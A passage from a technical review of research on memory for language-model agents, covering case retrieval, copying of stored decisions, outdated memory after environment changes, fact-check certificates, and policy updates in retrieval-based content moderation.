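Memento, the agent built by Zhou and colleagues, answers research questions by searching the web. One language model, GPT-4.1, plans the steps, and another, usually o4-mini, carries them out. Before planning, the agent looks up past tasks in a library that records each task, the plan used, and a reward of 1 if the plan led to the right answer or 0 if it did not. The planner is given both successes and failures.

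The simpler version of Memento picks the past tasks most similar to the present one. The other version trains a small network, Q(s, c), to estimate the probability that the agent will succeed at task s after reading case c. After each task, the network adjusts itself to reduce

−r · log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is the reward. This quantity is small when the network expected the outcome that occurred. In theory, the agent then draws case c from its memory M with probability

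μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′)/α), summed over all cases c′

The constant α controls how strongly the agent favours cases with higher Q values. With two cases whose Q values are 0.9 and 0.6, the agent draws the better one 95% of the time if α is 0.1 and 57% of the time if α is 1. In practice, though, it takes the few cases with the highest Q values.

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on unfamiliar tasks by filling the library from four question sets and using three others for the test: MusiQue (512 questions), PopQA (512) and Bamboogle (125). The cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. On Bamboogle, 9.6 points is only 12 questions. The new sets differ in style and subject, but the right answer to any given question stays the same, so this tests covariate shift. The shift was fairly mild, because several of the old and new sets require combining facts from different pages,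 and a good search plan for one should suit another.

A second experiment suggests a smaller benefit. The agent went through about 3,000 questions five times. Without past cases, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.5%. When a learned rule chose cases for it to use, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4%. On each pass, accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher with cases than without, so most of the improvement over time had some other cause. Choosing cases by similarity alone did at most about 1 point worse than the learned rule.

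The learned rule may credit the wrong cases. On an easy task, the agent succeeds whatever it reads, so a useless case can get a high Q. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with U-Mem, a system that stores short written lessons from past tasks. U-Mem credits a lesson only with the difference between the agent's result with that lesson and its result with none. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, a small model scored 52.4% when U-Mem chose the lessons and 47.8% when they were chosen by similarity alone.

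### Why agents copy past decisions

When a new task resembles a stored one, an agent tends to produce a similar output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000) and one identified attacks on a network (1,200). As their libraries of past tasks grew, the agents found closer matches and their outputs became more like the stored ones. Two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed the same pattern on the driving tasks.

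The resemblance alone does not prove that the agents copied anything, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further driving experiment. They kept the same retrieved cases but replaced the recorded paths with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better, so it must have been using the recorded decisions.

Copying can help or harm. Let f be how often the agent follows the retrieved case, m how often the case's decision is right for the present task, and a the agent's accuracy when it decides for itself. Its accuracy with cases is then

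f · m + (1 − f) · a

and its gain over working alone is f · (m − a). Cases help if their decisions are right more often than the agent's own. In a precedent mismatch, such as the old refund for a faulty blender and today's customer who dislikes the colour, m falls although the case looks as relevant as ever. The next table uses invented numbers, with f at 80%.

| Model | Alone | Cases right 90% of the time | Cases right 50% of the time |
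|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 86% | 54% |
| Large | 85% | 89% | 57% |

The large model gains 4 points from good cases and loses 28 to bad ones, while the small model gains 16 and loses 16. As with documents, the larger model loses more because more of its answers were right to begin with. It can avoid the loss if it can identify which cases do not fit, which would lower f for those cases only.

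### Storing mistakes and removing misleading cases

An agent that adds its own decisions to the library can also copy its own mistakes. Xiong and colleagues compared a small fixed library of correct cases with three ways of adding new ones.

| Cases added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
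| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new case made the libraries more than ten times as large but gave worse results than storing none on all three tasks, though the difference on network attacks was tiny. Storing only correct cases gave the best results on all three. Identifying correct cases required known answers, so the shop would need an employee to check decisions before the assistant saved them. A language model's approval was a poor substitute for known answers on the driving tasks.

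Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting cases that had been used at least five times and had led to poor results. When they judged the results by the known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting cases lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

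Many of the deleted cases looked similar to the current task, but the agent's output did not resemble the outputs stored in those cases. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, and suggest that such cases force the agent to fall back on its own reasoning. If the agent instead followed a case that did not fit the task, the error could be more harmful and harder to spot, because the wrong output would resemble the stored one.

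Mistakes can be worth keeping if they are labeled as mistakes. U-Mem scored 51.6% on HotpotQA with lessons drawn only from failures, each compared with a correct solution. It scored 50.8% with lessons drawn only from successes and 52.4% with both. The differences are small, but storing failures in this form did not cause the harm that Xiong and colleagues saw.

A lesson from a failure can also describe how two similar problems differ. In one mathematics problem, eight people choose among 16 chairs so that nobody sits next to two others. A model without memory failed all five attempts because it treated this as the more common problem in which no two people may sit next to each other. After a stronger model supplied a correct solution, U-Mem stored advice on telling the two problems apart, and the agent then succeeded. The advice came from the same problem, so the example illustrates the idea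 without testing it. In the shop, a similar note might be "before following a past case in which a refund was given after the limit, check whether the item was faulty".

Another safeguard is to show no past case when none is close enough. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) applies this to agents in simulated kitchens and homes. The system describes each scene as a network of objects and retrieves a past action only if the stored scene is within a set distance of the present one. This can exclude remote cases, but it protects less against a precedent mismatch, which looks close by definition, unless the scene description includes the detail that distinguishes the two cases.

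### How much similarity matters

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely past tasks matched new ones. For each test question, they found the most similar question among those used to fill the memory, then averaged these similarities over the test. Across four tests, this average had a correlation of 0.888 with the benefit from memory. With only four data points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

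The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The last column lets us compare adding memory with doubling the model's size.

| Test | 7B alone | 7B with memory | 14B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 mathematics problems) | 6.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| HotpotQA (500 questions) | 37.8 | 52.4 | 60.0 |
| AdvancedIF (329 complex instructions) | 45.1 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
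| HelpSteer3 (500 science and engineering requests) | 56.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues single out AIME, whose problems follow recurring patterns, as the test that benefited most. The 7B model's AIME score doubled, but only from an average of two problems to four. Its HotpotQA score rose by more than twice as many points. The ranking, and therefore the correlation, depends on whether the benefit is measured as a relative gain or in points.

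Memory made up for the smaller model's size on AIME and AdvancedIF but not on the other two tests. Even this comparison gave memory an advantage, because stronger Gemini models supplied correct solutions when the small model failed. Adding memory to the 14B model raised its scores by 2 to 7 points, so the shop could benefit from using a larger model and memory together.

Xiong and colleagues changed the mix of tasks over time by sorting the hospital and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and giving the agents one group after another. The agents generally performed about as well as they did on the unsorted tasks. But the test provides little evidence about whether memory protected them, because it had no agent without memory for comparison and changed only the order of the tasks.

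### Can a weaker model use a stronger model's experience?

A model can use a case library that another model filled. The shop could let an expensive model handle tickets for a month and then give its records to a cheap model. *ExperienceIndex* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with questions about long conversations stored in files. The system records which files helped to answer past questions, how they helped and which passages mattered.

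| Model | Experience from | Score | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 82.2 | $14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 88.8 | $7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | $8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 88.8 | $155 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | $93 |

When GPT-5 Mini used experience from Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, it matched Gemini using the same experience, at less than a tenth of the cost. The test had only about 100 questions, so the gap between GPT-5 Mini's scores with its own experience and with Gemini's was about four questions.

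The new questions were also quite familiar, because four fifths of the questions were already in the memory and concerned the same conversations. For example, one stored question was how long a woman named Jolene had been doing yoga, and the record contained her reply, "about 3 years". A new question was what year she had started.

On six other sets of tasks, GPT-5 Mini used experience only from its own runs on the same set or, in one case, on a related set. It beat Gemini 3 Flash, which had no experience to draw on, on one of the six, by one point. On fixing software bugs, experience raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 58.2 to 60.2, while Gemini scored 76.5 without any. Knowing where to look seems to help a weak model most when finding the evidence is the hard part of the task.

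*ExperienceIndex* instructs the model to check past experience against the current files and to trust the files if the two disagree. Removing this instruction lowered GPT-5 Mini's score from 88.8 to 85.0. No file changed during the test, so the drop reflects mistakes and irrelevant records rather than outdated ones. The same instruction could help the shop, where the assistant should trust the policy page over an old ticket.

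### Does the benefit grow with model size?

*Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models that operate websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The system compresses each past attempt into eight lists of numbers, which saves space and keeps details such as where a button was. For each task, it retrieves 10 successful attempts from a library of 10,000 and feeds their lists directly to the model. The paper reports that larger models benefit more from this memory.

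| Model | Alone | With memory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 20.4% | 26.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 22.9% | 27.6% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.9% | 32.4% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 12.5% | 31.9% | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 22.5% | 33.9% | 11.4 |

The table only partly supports that conclusion. Among the newer Qwen3 models, the largest gained the most. Of the two older models, the smaller gained more (19.4 points at 7 billion parameters, compared with 11.4 at 32 billion), partly because it started so low. A trend across all the sizes mixes two generations of models.

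The smallest model with memory did better than the largest without it. This is limited evidence for memory over size, because size made little difference here. Without memory, the 32B model was only 2 points ahead of the 2B one. The smaller models with memory also used a larger model's work, since a 32B model had produced the successful attempts in the library.

The gains were larger when tasks shared a procedure. On Coursera, where tasks involve similar sequences of searching and filtering, the 7B model's success rate rose from 2% to 36%. On Wikipedia, where most tasks are short lookups, it rose from 38% to 47%. In the shop, old tickets may similarly be most useful for requests that require several steps.

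### Adding examples of unfamiliar content

In all these tests, the right decision for a given task stayed the same. Content moderation offers better evidence on changed rules, because platforms often revise what they allow. A moderation system can retrieve the written policy or examples of past decisions, and moderators can edit either without retraining the model.

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind. For each prompt to an AI model, it retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters then uses them to classify the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured how well the system ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

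The system scored 0.229 on an unfamiliar set of prompts when it used its original library of 7,050 examples. Adding 1,691 examples from outside the training data, including some from the same source as the test, raised the score to 0.791. On a second set, which was more like the training data, the score rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

The first gain probably overstates the benefit, because all the safe examples in that set were photo captions. The system could learn from the new examples to recognise captions rather than to judge safety. The experiment also added unfamiliar content without reversing any earlier decision, so it tests covariate shift more than a change of policy.

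### Editing the written policy

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested a change of rules. Their Contextual Policy Engine retrieves parts of a written hate-speech policy, and a language model decides whether a message breaks the policy. They added Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people to the list of protected groups, then tested the system on 1,380 new messages about these groups. F1 combines the share of hateful messages that a system flags with the share of flagged messages that are hateful, and a perfect score is 1.

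| System | F1, original groups | F1, added groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Policy Engine | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI, all types of harm | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| OpenAI, hate only | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard, hate only | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective, hate only | 0.851 | 0.143 |

Willats and colleagues updated only their own system, so the other scores mainly reflect whether each developer had already chosen to protect these groups. OpenAI's broader setting did almost as well as the edited policy without being updated for the change. Willats and colleagues also did not test the Contextual Policy Engine on the new groups with the old policy, which would have shown how much the edit contributed.

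Their next experiment is more informative because it reversed the right answer for the same messages. With all three groups on the document's list, the system flagged 94% to 99% of the attacks on each. Willats and colleagues then removed one group at a time from the document, and the system accepted 97% to 99% of the messages about that group.

The edits had side effects. Removing furries from the list lowered detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 86%, and removing homeless people lowered it to 85%. A shop that edits one rule should also test requests the edit was not supposed to affect. The messages came from templates and were fairly easy to classify, so harder tests would be useful. The tests should also be independent, because Willats and colleagues work for the company that offers the system.

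### Editing thousands of cases

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted to a policy change by editing cases instead. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the social network RedNote, and 20 moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, while the posts stayed the same.

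The CaseLaw system uses one model to pick out the telling phrases and main claim of each post and another to convert this description into an embedding. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in its library. Each case votes for its own label only if the new post meets that case's similarity threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if there are none. No language model reads the retrieved cases, so none can ignore them.

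After the policy changed, Lu and colleagues updated the affected cases but did not change the models. The table shows recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a system identified correctly, averaged over the four levels. The last column estimates what each system would score if it kept applying the old policy. Its recall would stay at its earlier value, a, on the 80% of posts whose labels did not change. On the other 20%, it would be right only when an old mistake matched the new label. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other three levels, the result is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)/3.

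| System | Before | After | Estimate under the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% | 68% |
| Class-RAG | 79% | 66% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| Model with a fixed case library | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| Model with the written policy only | 50% | 46% | 43% |

CaseLaw lost 1 point, while the fine-tuned model lost 11. Precision, the share of posts given a label that deserved it, also fell less for CaseLaw (from 84.6% to 82.9%) than for the fine-tuned model (from 77.2% to 65.1%).

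The estimate is close for the model with a fixed library, which did keep its old cases. Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model also came close to their estimates, so they behaved much as if nobody had updated them. The result is good evidence that relabelling cases lets a system follow a new policy, but weaker evidence that relabelling works better than retraining, because a model that had properly learned the new labels should have recovered most of its losses.

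The model with only the written policy had about 35 billion parameters and did far worse than CaseLaw before and after the change. Examples may therefore be more useful than a policy document when the rule depends on tone and context, which are hard to describe in writing. But CaseLaw also had a better description of each post. In a simpler test that separated safe from unsafe posts, it identified 85% to 88% of each kind with these descriptions and only 65% to 69% with embeddings of the raw posts. The model that writes the descriptions was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, so CaseLaw still needs initial training, although it avoids retraining after a policy change.

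None of the moderation experiments compares two sizes of the same model under a changed policy, so they cannot show whether a larger model would follow an edited policy or library more faithfully.

### How many cases someone has to edit

Willats and colleagues changed a policy by editing a list. The change affected a fifth of the posts overall. If it affected the same share of the 40,000 cases in CaseLaw's library, about 8,000 of them needed new labels.

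Because the cases vote, the result can often be right even if moderators miss some of them when relabelling. If all 16 cases nearest to a post should have the new label, and moderators have relabelled a random 80% of such cases, more than half of the 16 will have the new label about 99% of the time. If moderators have relabelled only 60%, this falls to 72%. Missed cases are more harmful when they are concentrated in one type of request, because most of the 16 may then have old labels.

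An agent that reads its cases cannot rely on large numbers of them in the same way. CaseLaw became more accurate as the number of votes rose from 4 to 16, but its accuracy changed little with 24. Memento did best with 4 cases and slightly worse with 32. U-Mem's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 52.4% with 3 lessons of each type to 48.8% with 10. When the prompt contains only a few cases, one that someone forgot to edit can make up a large part of what the agent reads.

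The shop cannot simply turn every refusal from days 31 to 60 into a refund. An employee may have refused one request because it came after the 30-day limit and another because the customer had broken the blender. Only the first decision should change. If the tickets include the reason, as CaseLaw's cases do, a search can find most of those that need a new label. Otherwise, someone has to reread them or delete them all. If nobody edits them, the assistant will have to learn the new rule from its own mistakes.

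## What happens when the environment changes and the stored cases do not?

If the refund rule changes and nobody updates the case library, the shop's assistant may keep repeating old decisions. In a large test of this problem, an agent with stored cases outperformed one without them while nothing changed, but did far worse after an unannounced change. Checking each case before reuse prevented most of the damage, but it takes work, sometimes as much as solving the task again.

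### A database that changes without notice

Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, notes and music. In one task, the agent has to repay a friend but knows only the friend's phone number. It must look up the number in the contacts, find the matching payment account and send the money. The agent attempts each task in six episodes. Every episode starts from a clean copy of the apps' databases, so earlier payments disappear, but the agent keeps its notes from earlier episodes.

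After the third episode, Ren and Zhang change the database so that the right answer or recipient is different. For example, the phone number may now belong to someone else. Nothing in the request or the apps indicates the change. In a matched run of the same task, they leave the database unchanged. For 700 of the tasks, the table shows how often an agent with a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in the last three episodes.

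| Agent | Nothing changed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| With retrieved notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |

The change in the environment caused an estimated loss of 64.8 points for the agent with notes and 2.8 points for the agent without them. These are difference-in-differences estimates, which subtract the movement in the matched run.

In all 1,260 cases where the agent had stored an answer before the change, it submitted that answer afterwards. The notes matched the requests perfectly, so a better search would not have helped. Success rose only from 14.7% in the first episode after the change to 20.3% in the next two. In the earlier example of the shop's library, employees' new decisions gradually outweighed the old ones. The agent in StaleWorld kept reusing its old answer, so it rarely worked out a new one to store.

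The results were more mixed on the 283 tasks that consisted purely of actions, such as payments. After the change, the agent completed 43.3% of these correctly with notes and 37.1% without, because the notes helped it finish within its limit of 15 calls to the model. But it also acted on the wrong target, for example by paying a stranger, in 16.8% of attempts with notes, compared with 0.1% without. Most of the failures without notes happened because the agent reached the call limit, and the shop would probably prefer those to refunds sent to the wrong person.

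### How much change can memory tolerate?

Ren and Zhang do not give a break-even point, but we can calculate one from the table. When nothing changed, notes raised success by 11.0 points. After a change, they lowered it by 50.5 points. If p is the share of tasks whose right answer has changed, notes raise overall success when

11.0 · (1 − p) > 50.5 · p

which means that p must be below 11.0 / (11.0 + 50.5), or about 18%. The shop's June extension changed the right decision for a fifth of requests, so unchecked notes would do slightly more harm than good.

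The 18% figure includes only changes that alter the answer. When Ren and Zhang changed unrelated records instead, success with notes stayed at about 83%.

The break-even point is much higher if we measure cost per success. An attempt with notes cost about half as much as one without, at commercial prices for the model's input and output. By the same method, each success would cost less with notes until about three quarters of the tasks had changed. But this measure leaves out the harm from wrong answers, such as payments to strangers.

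### How severe the test is

StaleWorld is close to a worst case for stored cases. The agent receives the same task six times, so its stored answer is for exactly that task. Every change alters the answer and lasts until the end. In the shop, by contrast, most requests differ at least a little from old ones, and most rule changes leave many decisions unchanged.

Ren and Zhang also ran several variations. In one, the agent kept notes on 56 tasks in a shared memory and later received reworded versions of the requests. In another, it attempted 87 more varied tasks, most requiring several steps. The table gives the break-even points, calculated the same way.

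| Tasks and model | Gain from notes when nothing changed | Loss from notes after a change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 tasks, 27B model | 11.0 points | 50.5 points | 18% |
| 87 varied tasks, 27B model | 4.2 | 18.4 | 19% |
| 56 reworded tasks, 27B model | 15.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 100-task sample, 27B model | 14.0 | 38.0 | 27% |
| Same 100 tasks, second model | 13.4 | 21.3 | 39% |

The collapse still occurred when the requests were reworded, so it does not depend on matching the exact words. On the varied tasks, both the benefit and the harm from notes were smaller, so the break-even point was almost unchanged.

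The second model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Without notes, it was much weaker, succeeding on 30.3% of the tasks after a change, compared with 66.3% for the 27B model. Bad notes could therefore lower its success rate by less, which explains its higher break-even point. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the two models differ in generation and architecture, and the weaker one has more parameters in total.

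Still, greater ability did not protect the 27B model from outdated notes. After a change, it submitted an outdated answer in 147 of 150 attempts at question tasks, while the weaker model did so in 95. The weaker model had probably solved fewer tasks before the change, so it had fewer old answers to repeat.

### When outdated notes still help

Memory did better in a test where agents could notice their mistakes and correct their notes. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 software tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_3d8a". The agents had to work out by trial and error what each tool did while completing five tasks in a row. Before each new task, seven of the names switched to different tools. Some agents also kept organised notes, which they could edit at every step, on the tools and on how they had solved earlier tasks.

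| Model | Episodes completed, without / with notes | Actions per completed episode | Calls to outdated names per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25% / 40% | 203 / 180 | 3.7 / 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% / 60% | 159 / 173 | 2.4 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% / 100% | 152 / 145 | 2.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% / 95% | 163 / 160 | 0.9 / 0.4 |

Notes raised the completion rate by 14 points on average and reduced the number of actions for three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more actions with notes, perhaps partly because it completed harder episodes that it would otherwise have failed. With fixed names, notes raised the completion rate by only 8 points, but both Gemini models already completed every episode without notes, so they could not improve. Each rate comes from 20 episodes, so one episode changes the rate by 5 points.

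Several features make this test milder than StaleWorld. Each switch leaves three quarters of the names unchanged. An agent that calls an outdated name usually discovers the problem at once, and it has up to 100 steps per task to recover. The agents without notes can also see their earlier steps, so the test compares organised notes with a raw history.

A newer model helped more than notes did. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes without notes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60% with them. But even the strong models recovered from the switches inefficiently. If a name that used to read files now lists folders, an agent can look up the old name of the folder tool, call that name, and repeat until it finds the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent's records are complete. With notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the right next step in this chain 12.8% of the time, about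 as often as random choice would (10.9%). It mostly searched through the tools, even though it had much of the information it needed to follow the chain.

### When does a mismatch cause an error?

A stored procedure can be wrong for a task without causing the model to make an error. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, distinguishes between a mismatch of memory and task, an error, and an error that the memory caused. Showing that the memory caused an error requires at least a comparison with the same model without the memory.

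Cao gave a model with 8 billion parameters a procedure for finding the cheapest purchase by picking the cheapest item in each category and adding up the prices. In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, but a different pair at $6 each came with a $5 discount. The procedure gives $8, but the best total is $7. The model found the $7 answer with each of three versions of the procedure, and also without the procedure.

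The model made none of the errors Cao predicted in 32 answers to eight such tasks, working without memory a quarter of the time. It answered each task only once under each condition, so this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. In an earlier trial, the model chose the correct $20.00 purchase when it had no stored procedure, but a $36.80 purchase when it had either of two procedures. Both procedures included an instruction to pick the cheapest items, so the model was not simply following outdated advice. Follow-up tests did not establish a cause.

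The prompt in these tests included all the current prices and discounts, so the model could detect that the procedure did not fit. In StaleWorld, the agent needed to look up the current facts, but the stored answer let it skip that step. This may explain most of the difference between the two results, though the models and tasks also differ. In the shop, an old ticket is probably less dangerous when the current policy page is next to it in the prompt.

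Having the current facts in the prompt does not remove the risk entirely. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model all the relevant parts of past conversations for 306 questions. The model got 36 wrong, and judge models attributed 16 of those errors to an outdated or incomplete view of the facts. That is 5% of the questions, which may be an overestimate because human reviewers tended to choose this cause less often than the judge models did.

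Changes that a conversation only implies are harder to notice. For example, an employee might remark that yesterday's refund on day 50 went through. Ren and Zhang cite the benchmark STALE as evidence that models fail to adjust in such cases. Fan and colleagues note that detecting these conflicts takes common sense, whereas their own benchmark states each change explicitly.

### Checking the facts behind a case

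Ren and Zhang repair the memory in StaleWorld by storing each answer with a derivation certificate, a short list of the facts the answer depended on and a way to look each one up. For the payment task, the certificate records which contact the phone number belonged to and that contact's payment address. In the shop, the certificate for a refusal on day 45 could record the policy page's 30-day limit.

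When the task comes up again, the system repeats the lookups without calling the language model. Let f₁ to f_r be the lookups and v₁ to v_r the values recorded earlier. The stored case passes if

f_j(current world) = v_j for every j from 1 to r

If the check passes, the agent reuses the answer or carries out the action on the stored target. If any value differs from the stored one, the agent solves the task from scratch and stores a new certificate. After the shop's June change, the lookup would return 60 days instead of 30, so the old refusal would fail the check.

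The next table adds certificates to the results on the 700 tasks. The last row shows the results for an agent that always knows whether a change has made its notes invalid.

| Agent | Nothing changed | After the change | Cost per success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 3.5 cents |
| Retrieved notes | 83.4% | 18.4% | 6.3 cents |
| Notes with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 2.3 cents |
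| Notes with perfect detection | 80.7% | 71.9% | 2.0 cents |

With certificates, the agent did slightly better after the change than an agent without memory, at about two thirds of the cost per success. It was behind in the first episode after the change, 65.7% to 70.1%, but then stored new answers and moved ahead in the next two, 73.1% to 68.3%. Perfect detection would have added only about 1 point, so most of the remaining failures have other causes, mainly running out of time.

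When nothing changed, certificates lowered success by 2.7 points compared with plain notes. Ren and Zhang attribute this to differences in the prompts and to the system deleting valid notes after unfinished attempts, rather than to errors in the checks. After a change, certificates raised success by 52.2 points. Certificates therefore give higher average success than plain notes once more than about 5% of tasks have changed (2.7 / (2.7 + 52.2)).

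The checks rejected all 537 outdated certificates in the first episode after the change. After Ren and Zhang altered unrelated records, 3,271 checks produced no false alarms.

Ren and Zhang wrote these checks by hand for each type of task, which takes work and knowledge of what each answer depends on. They also had the model write its own checks for the 87 varied tasks. With the model's checks, the success rate was 65.1% when nothing changed and 55.9% after a change. Without memory, it was 59.4% when nothing changed and 55.2% after a change. In the first episode after the change, the model's checks rejected 34 of 37 invalid certificates. The three certificates they missed had left out a relevant fact.

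Another version told the model which fact had changed, for example that the limit was 30 days and is now 60. On the 100-task sample, this raised the 27B model's success rate after a change only slightly, from 71.7% to 72.3%. The weaker model's rate fell from 38.0% to 34.0%, perhaps because it mixed up the old and new values when shown both.

The shop could use certificates only for tickets that include the reason for the decision. If an employee refused a refund without recording why, the system could not identify which fact to check.

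### When checking costs as much as solving

Some answers depend on so many facts that checking them saves nothing. Let v be the share of stored cases that are still valid. Checking first costs less than always solving from scratch if

cost of checking < v · (cost of solving − cost of reusing)

Suppose solving a task costs 12 cents and reusing an answer costs 2. If 80% of cases are still valid, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 cents. If only 30% are valid, it must cost less than 3 cents, because most checks then lead to solving the task anyway.

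Ren and Zhang simulated this in 5,000 settings. For answers that depend on a single fact, checking first took an average of 6.04 units per task, while solving from scratch took 11.49. For totals and other answers that combine many records, both took 11.52. The shop could easily check a refusal that depends on the refund limit and the purchase date, but it would have to add up this month's refunds again to check a stored total.

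A shorter check may miss some changes. For example, a short certificate for someone's most-played song stores the list of songs and the play counts of only the top three, so it misses a song that jumps from tenth place to first. Ren and Zhang created 18 such jumps, and the short certificates caught none of them. Checking every item caught all 18 but took an average of 27.6 lookups instead of 8.8. This was still less work than having the language model solve the task again.

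### Learning from surprising outcomes

An agent that can't look up the facts behind a case can compare new outcomes with those in its memory. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. When the agent acts, the system finds past records of the same action in matching situations and treats the new outcome as a surprise if it is rare or absent in those records. After enough surprises in a row, the system repeats the action several times, deletes the old records and stores the new outcomes.

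Yin and Du tested this with GPT-4o in three environments: a simulated shop (WebShop), a grid with holes to avoid (FrozenLake), and a car that has to get up a hill (MountainCar). They changed each environment twice. The table gives success rates over 20 rounds before the changes, after the first change, and after the second.

| Agent | WebShop | FrozenLake | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15 / 5 / 0% | 0 / 5 / 0% | 85 / 75 / 55% |
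| Plain memory | 85 / 0 / 0% | 85 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 90% |
| Plain memory with GLOVE | 85 / 85 / 95% | 80 / 75 / 80% | 100 / 100 / 100% |

GLOVE restored most of the benefit of memory where it had disappeared. In WebShop and FrozenLake, unlike in StaleWorld, outdated memory was hardly worse than no memory, because the agent almost always failed without memory. In MountainCar, outdated memory was still clearly better than none. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how well the model can do the task by itself.

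Simple rules that favour recent records can leave an agent stuck. In a FrozenLake test with another model, moving down led into a hole after the first change but became safe again after the second. An agent that kept only the latest outcome of each action never moved down in 381 moves, so it never discovered that doing so was safe again. It succeeded in 16 of 20 rounds after the first change and in none after the second. When every method had the same number of moves, GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best of six simpler rules succeeded 18 times. The shop's assistant could get stuck in the same way if it refuses every request on day 45, because it would never see an employee approve one.

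Surprises are less informative when outcomes vary by chance. Yin and Du show that, with 95% confidence, the frequency of an outcome in n past records is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of its true probability. With 20 records, that is a margin of 30 percentage points. They also calculate how many repeats are enough to measure the new behaviour. For an action with two possible outcomes, estimating each probability to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes up to 220 repeats. If the outcome is always the same, one repeat is enough.

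Some actions, such as payments, are not safe to repeat. GLOVE can instead hide the suspect record and wait for similar situations to arise naturally. In FrozenLake, waiting delayed recovery by 6 episodes for one change and 9 for the other.

Even with this precaution, the agent has to act on an outdated record at least once before it can see an unexpected result. Certificates can prevent that first mistake. On their 100-task sample, Ren and Zhang tested a rule that deleted a note after it led to a failure, and they told the system about every failure. With this rule, success in the three episodes after the change averaged 59.3%, compared with 66.3% without memory and 71.7% with certificates. The agent also acted on the wrong target 10 times under the deletion rule, but never with certificates.

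### Expiry dates

The simplest protection is to stop using a case after a fixed time. Ren and Zhang compared expiry dates with the version of certificates that tells the model what has changed. Each run had ten episodes, and the answers changed at unpredictable times.

| Rule for reusing a note | Success after a change | Model calls per episode, whole run |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 12.0% | 4.2 |
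| Solve again after 2 episodes | 69.6% | 7.3 |
| Solve again after 3 episodes | 70.1% | 6.4 |
| Solve again after 4 episodes | 65.8% | 5.7 |
| Certificates | 89.1% | 3.4 |

Expiry dates prevented most of the damage, but they made the agent solve tasks again when nothing relevant had changed, and they let it use outdated notes until those notes expired. Expiry dates could still be useful in the shop for old tickets with no recorded reason, since the shop can't check those with certificates.

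### Deciding which facts to recheck

If checks use up time that an agent needs for its tasks, it has to choose which facts to check. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, estimate the probability q that each stored fact is now wrong. Without new evidence, this probability moves towards a long-run value q∞:

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) · e^(−κΔ)

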